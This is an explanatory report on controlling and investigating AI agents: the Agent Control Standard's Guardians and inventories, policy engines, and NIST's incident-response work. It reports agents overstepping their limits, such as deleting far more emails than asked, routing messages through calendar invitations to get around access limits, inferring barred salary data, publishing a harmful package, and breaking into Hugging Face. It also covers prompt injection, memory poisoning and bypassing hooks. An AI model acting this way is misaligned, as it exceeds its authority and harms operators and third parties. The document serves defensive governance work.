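The third part of ACS is an inventory called an Agent Bill of Materials. Software companies already publish lists of the components in their products, in formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX. Fogel argues that a fixed list is of little use for an agent, whose models, MCP servers, tools, memory stores and data sources can change while it works. The ACS inventory is therefore meant to update as the agent runs.

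If a CVE entry appeared for the clinic's stock server, the clinic could search its inventory to see which agents had used the server and when. This would help with the inventory of MCP software that the NSA recommends. But for a remote server, the inventory can record only what the server reports about itself. The pharmacy chain's inventory could list Northway's agent, but not the model or the subcontractors that Northway keeps private.

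### How far the work has got

The current version of the Agent Control Standard, 0.1.0, is a public preview. In July, the roadmap in its repository listed three later stages without dates.

| Stage | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Requirements, hook definitions and record formats |
| 1 | Working hooks, a sample Guardian, and support for MCP and A2A clients |
| 2 | Software that produces inventories in existing formats |
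| 3 | Extensions that let MCP and A2A support denying and modifying actions, and a sample agent that supports both |

The late arrival of stage 3 matters less when a platform wants to stop its own agent's tool call, because the platform can decline to send the call, which requires no change to MCP. But without an extension, an agent at another company has no standard way to learn that a Guardian refused or altered its request. ACS cannot add that extension alone, because the maintainers of MCP and A2A decide what goes into their protocols.

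Adoption is hard to judge. Pillar, a founding contributor, said in June that it was adopting ACS across its products. The launch announcement invited platform developers to take part but named no agent platform that had built in the hooks. Without those hooks, a security company can write a Guardian but has nowhere to attach it.

The two coordinators named at the launch, Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros, work at Zenity, which sells security products for agents. Zenity and Pillar would benefit from an open interface because it would let their products control agents that other companies make. Customers would benefit too, since they could change suppliers without rebuilding every check. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes portable policies as one of its aims.

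Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, so a buyer who reads that a product "supports ACS" can't tell which one is meant without asking. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes a policy engine that an agent's platform calls at set points. The engine stores nothing between calls, so the platform must send all the information it needs with each call. To stop the ten payments of $900, for example, the platform would have to include the earlier payments in its request.

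### Who writes the policy

ACS standardises how a platform requests a verdict but lets each organisation set the rules for reaching it. Two clinics could both use ACS, one with a strict limit on unusual orders and the other with a Guardian that permits everything. A buyer could not tell from an ACS support label which of these a product resembled.

A bank has staff who can write and test such rules. Priya's clinic would probably buy a ready-made set from a security company. The set might include a spending limit, but it would not include how many gloves the clinic normally uses. Someone at the clinic would have to supply that number and update it if the clinic grew.

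### What happens if a platform omits a hook

A Guardian can evaluate only the actions reported to it. ACS has a small mandatory core, and each deployment chooses which further layers to add. If a platform checks tool calls but has no hook for stored memories, an attacker could plant a false price in the agent's memory, and it would not reach the Guardian until the agent proposed a purchase based on it.

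Developers can leave gaps even when a platform offers every hook. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets developers write a check for each kind of event, but if they don't write one, the action proceeds. This default makes the framework easier to adopt, but it also makes a forgotten check look the same as a decision to allow everything.

Microsoft's policy engine, by contrast, fails closed, which means it blocks an action when a policy breaks or evidence is missing. That does not help if the platform never calls the engine. An agent that can run code might also bypass the payment tool, which has the hook, and reach the payment service directly. A network barrier that lets only the tool reach the service would close that route.

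An inventory could help expose such gaps. If it lists a payment tool but the trace contains no payment events for a month, either nobody used the tool or its calls bypassed the hook. An auditor could compare the trace with the bank statement to find out which.

### What a Guardian can know about intent

A Guardian can have more information than the payment server because the platform can send it Priya's request and the steps that followed. If it also had data on the clinic's normal usage, it could detect that she asked for a three-month supply and the assistant proposed enough for nine months. It cannot recover a condition that Priya never mentioned.

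A numeric rule is easy to repeat and audit but misses cases that its author did not foresee. A language model could read the whole conversation and spot a wider range of mistakes, but it could also misread the conversation or follow an instruction hidden in it. Microsoft's design combines the two by letting models and other classifiers supply evidence, which a fixed policy turns into a verdict. The same evidence always produces the same verdict, although the evidence may still be wrong.

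### Delay and false refusals

Each check delays the agent, which has to wait for the verdict. Suppose a task includes 30 tool calls, with one check before each call and another on its result. At 20 milliseconds per check, the 60 checks add 1.2 seconds. If a language model does the checking and takes two seconds each time, they add two minutes. A two-minute delay may not matter for an overnight stock order, but it would for a customer waiting on the phone.

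Wrong refusals are likely to be the larger cost, because harmful actions are usually a small share of the total. Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A Guardian that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would produce:

- correct stops: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a day
- wrong stops: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50 a day

About eleven of every twelve stops would be mistakes. Reducing the rate of wrong stops to 0.1% would leave about five mistaken stops a day, so roughly half of all stops would be justified. A company can get closer to that by checking only risky actions, such as payments and outside email, but it then relies on its own judgement of what is risky.

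These numbers are invented, because neither the launch announcement nor Fogel's post gives measurements of delay or wrong refusals. Kaptein and colleagues, whose path policies resemble what a Guardian might run, published no experiments either. Buyers will need measurements from real deployments to compare Guardians.

In its March submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) argued that people lose much of the benefit of using an agent if they must approve every action. It preferred that people set the direction, review the results and intervene when something goes wrong. Reviewing results afterwards works for a draft report, which a person can still correct. The case for approval beforehand is much stronger for a payment or a file deletion, which may be impossible to reverse.

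### What a log must hold

If no check stops a harmful action, investigators need to find out who authorised it. Kotz reports comments from two industry coalitions that want records of identities, the terms of each delegation and the context of the transaction. For Maria's overpayment, that would mean combining records from three organisations.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who would hold it |
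|---|---|---|
| What did Maria ask for? | Her original message | The museum |
| What did her assistant pass on? | The task and the limits in the token | The museum and the accounting firm |
| Which agent called the bank? | The caller's identity and the tool's inputs | The accounting firm and the bank |
| Who or what let the payment through? | The verdict, the policy in force and the name of anyone who approved it | Whoever ran the check |
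| What software was running? | The inventory at that moment | Each organisation, for its own agent |

The records also need a shared identifier, or investigators will have to match them by time and amount. MCP already documents fields for trace identifiers, but all three organisations would have to store the identifiers and pass them on.

The ACS repository has the more ambitious goal of letting a company trace any action back to the originating task and "the reasoning behind it". A log can preserve the text a model produced before it acted, but that text may not accurately explain the action. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) lists unobservable decision rationales among the problems that ordinary incident response does not adequately address. It warns that a company may shut down far more than it needs to if it cannot tell how far an incident has spread.

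A complete log is useful only if somebody reads it, as Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argues. The law firm also points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the key record and may not look at it until somebody outside complains.

Organisations also need to describe incidents in the same way. ISO/IEC 25870 covers the data elements for reporting incidents with AI systems. According to NIST's workshop slides, *ISO/IEC 25870*, the work has drawn on CVE, ATLAS and US regulators' systems for reporting on medical devices and unsafe consumer products. The regulators' systems are a useful model because a medical device can injure a patient without being attacked.

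### When nobody broke in

Most official guidance on security incidents assumes an attacker. Anthropic's submission gives three examples that do not fit:

- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and everything that one particular person sent. The user meant only the emails that met both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
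- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, public information and job offers in shared storage.

In the first example, if the user received 400 emails last month and has 300 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the agent deletes 680 emails when the user wanted to delete only 20.

Anthropic argues that the phrase "without lawful authority" in FISMA's definition of an incident does not fit these agents, because they used access somebody gave them. It adds that the definition was written with data in mind, while the harm often lies in what an agent does. All seven example incidents in NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, begin with the words "an attacker". Microsoft raised the same objection, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

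The argument is strong for the deleted emails but weaker for the other two examples. FISMA's definition also covers violations of security or acceptable-use policies. A company that forbids staff to get around access limits could apply the same policy to its agents, and the calendar message would then count as an incident. Anthropic, which describes these failures as neither conventional bugs nor user errors, also has an interest in the outcome because it sells the models. A customer might reasonably say that an agent is defective if it deletes 660 more emails than it should.

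Anthropic asked NIST for shared vocabulary rather than a strict test, since whether an action was wrong often depends on what the user wanted.

### NIST's two lines of work

On 14 May NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides by two NIST staff members, divides incidents by whether the AI system is the target or the source of the harm.

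| | AI under attack | Misuse or malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Prompt injection, stolen models, poisoned data | Criminal use, invented facts, agents that exploit flaws in how someone specified their goal |
| NIST's plan | Update existing practices for responding to cyber incidents | Write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction |
| Scope | Cybersecurity | Harm, particularly to national security and public safety |

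Maria's €500 overpayment would count as a malfunction, but it is far too small to be a national security issue. The second line of work may therefore have a category for the museum's problem but no advice about it.

More than 400 people took part in the workshop. In its November bulletin on the resulting report, NIST listed an update to SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work. Other areas include collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the organisations that deploy models, and users.

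### The October practices

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that partly answer Anthropic's request. They define an "SI control incident" (SI is the US government's new term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls and measures may be implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

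If an attacker directs the agent, for example through prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. The table applies the two definitions to cases from this account.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident under FISMA? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes 680 emails instead of 20 | Probably not | Unclear, because it exceeded the request but may have broken no control |
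| The agent sends a message through a calendar invitation | If it broke a company policy | Probably, because it got around a limit on its access |
| An agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice and leaks files | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Priya's assistant orders 180 boxes | No | Probably not, because the payment was within its limit |

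The practices also cover near-misses, in which an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports on both accidents and near-misses, which lets investigators study single cases and look for patterns across many. An ACS trace could supply some near-miss reports, since it would record harmful actions that a Guardian stopped.

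Several of the recommended practices apply directly to the July attack. The agencies advise organisations to use infrastructure once and then discard it, and to let agents communicate only through intended channels, which would exclude an improvised message board. They also recommend a monitored gateway for any network access, a way to stop agents quickly, and security controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. After an incident, they advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents.

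The document calls for each organisation to set its own severity criteria but defers work on incident severity scores. Two companies could therefore rate the same incident differently, and only one might decide it was serious enough to report.

### Who tells the affected third party

In a TechRadar opinion piece on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticised NIST for a playbook that leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The playbook is almost certainly the October document, which Townsend (2026) had described in similar terms in SecurityWeek's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, as practices for "rogue AI agent incidents".

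The October document's eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, which it lists before notifying the government and informing the public. It also asks organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on them. They are also written mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that they particularly concern unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The practices may apply to organisations that only use such agents, but the clinic and the museum are not the main audience.

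The workshop's definitions had a similar gap. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. Neither definition covers a direct message to the business whose system an agent has entered.

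Suppose Priya's assistant, looking for cheaper gloves, found a way into a wholesaler's customer database. Data protection laws generally require the organisation that holds customers' data, here the wholesaler, to notify them. But the wholesaler may not know about the intrusion, and the clinic may never read the log that records it. Even if the wholesaler noticed something odd, an MCP server's records might identify the client only by a self-reported, unverified name.

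The pharmacy chain's contract with Northway could require prompt notice. But an agent can also harm someone who has no relationship with its operator. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* discusses a case from Anthropic's tests in which an agent published a software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package harmed a company that the agent did not know existed. PyPI's security systems removed the package. The article suggests that few cyber insurance policies account for harm of this kind.

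Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* notes that the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed between 21 July and 4 August all happened during evaluations, not ordinary commercial use. In an evaluation, one organisation usually runs the agents and holds the records, so it is the obvious choice to contact the victim. In Maria's chain, the museum, the accounting firm and the companies that supplied their models could each expect one of the others to contact the victim.

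NIST's workshop included a panel on this division of responsibilities. NIST's published agenda lists among the speakers Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months after the workshop.
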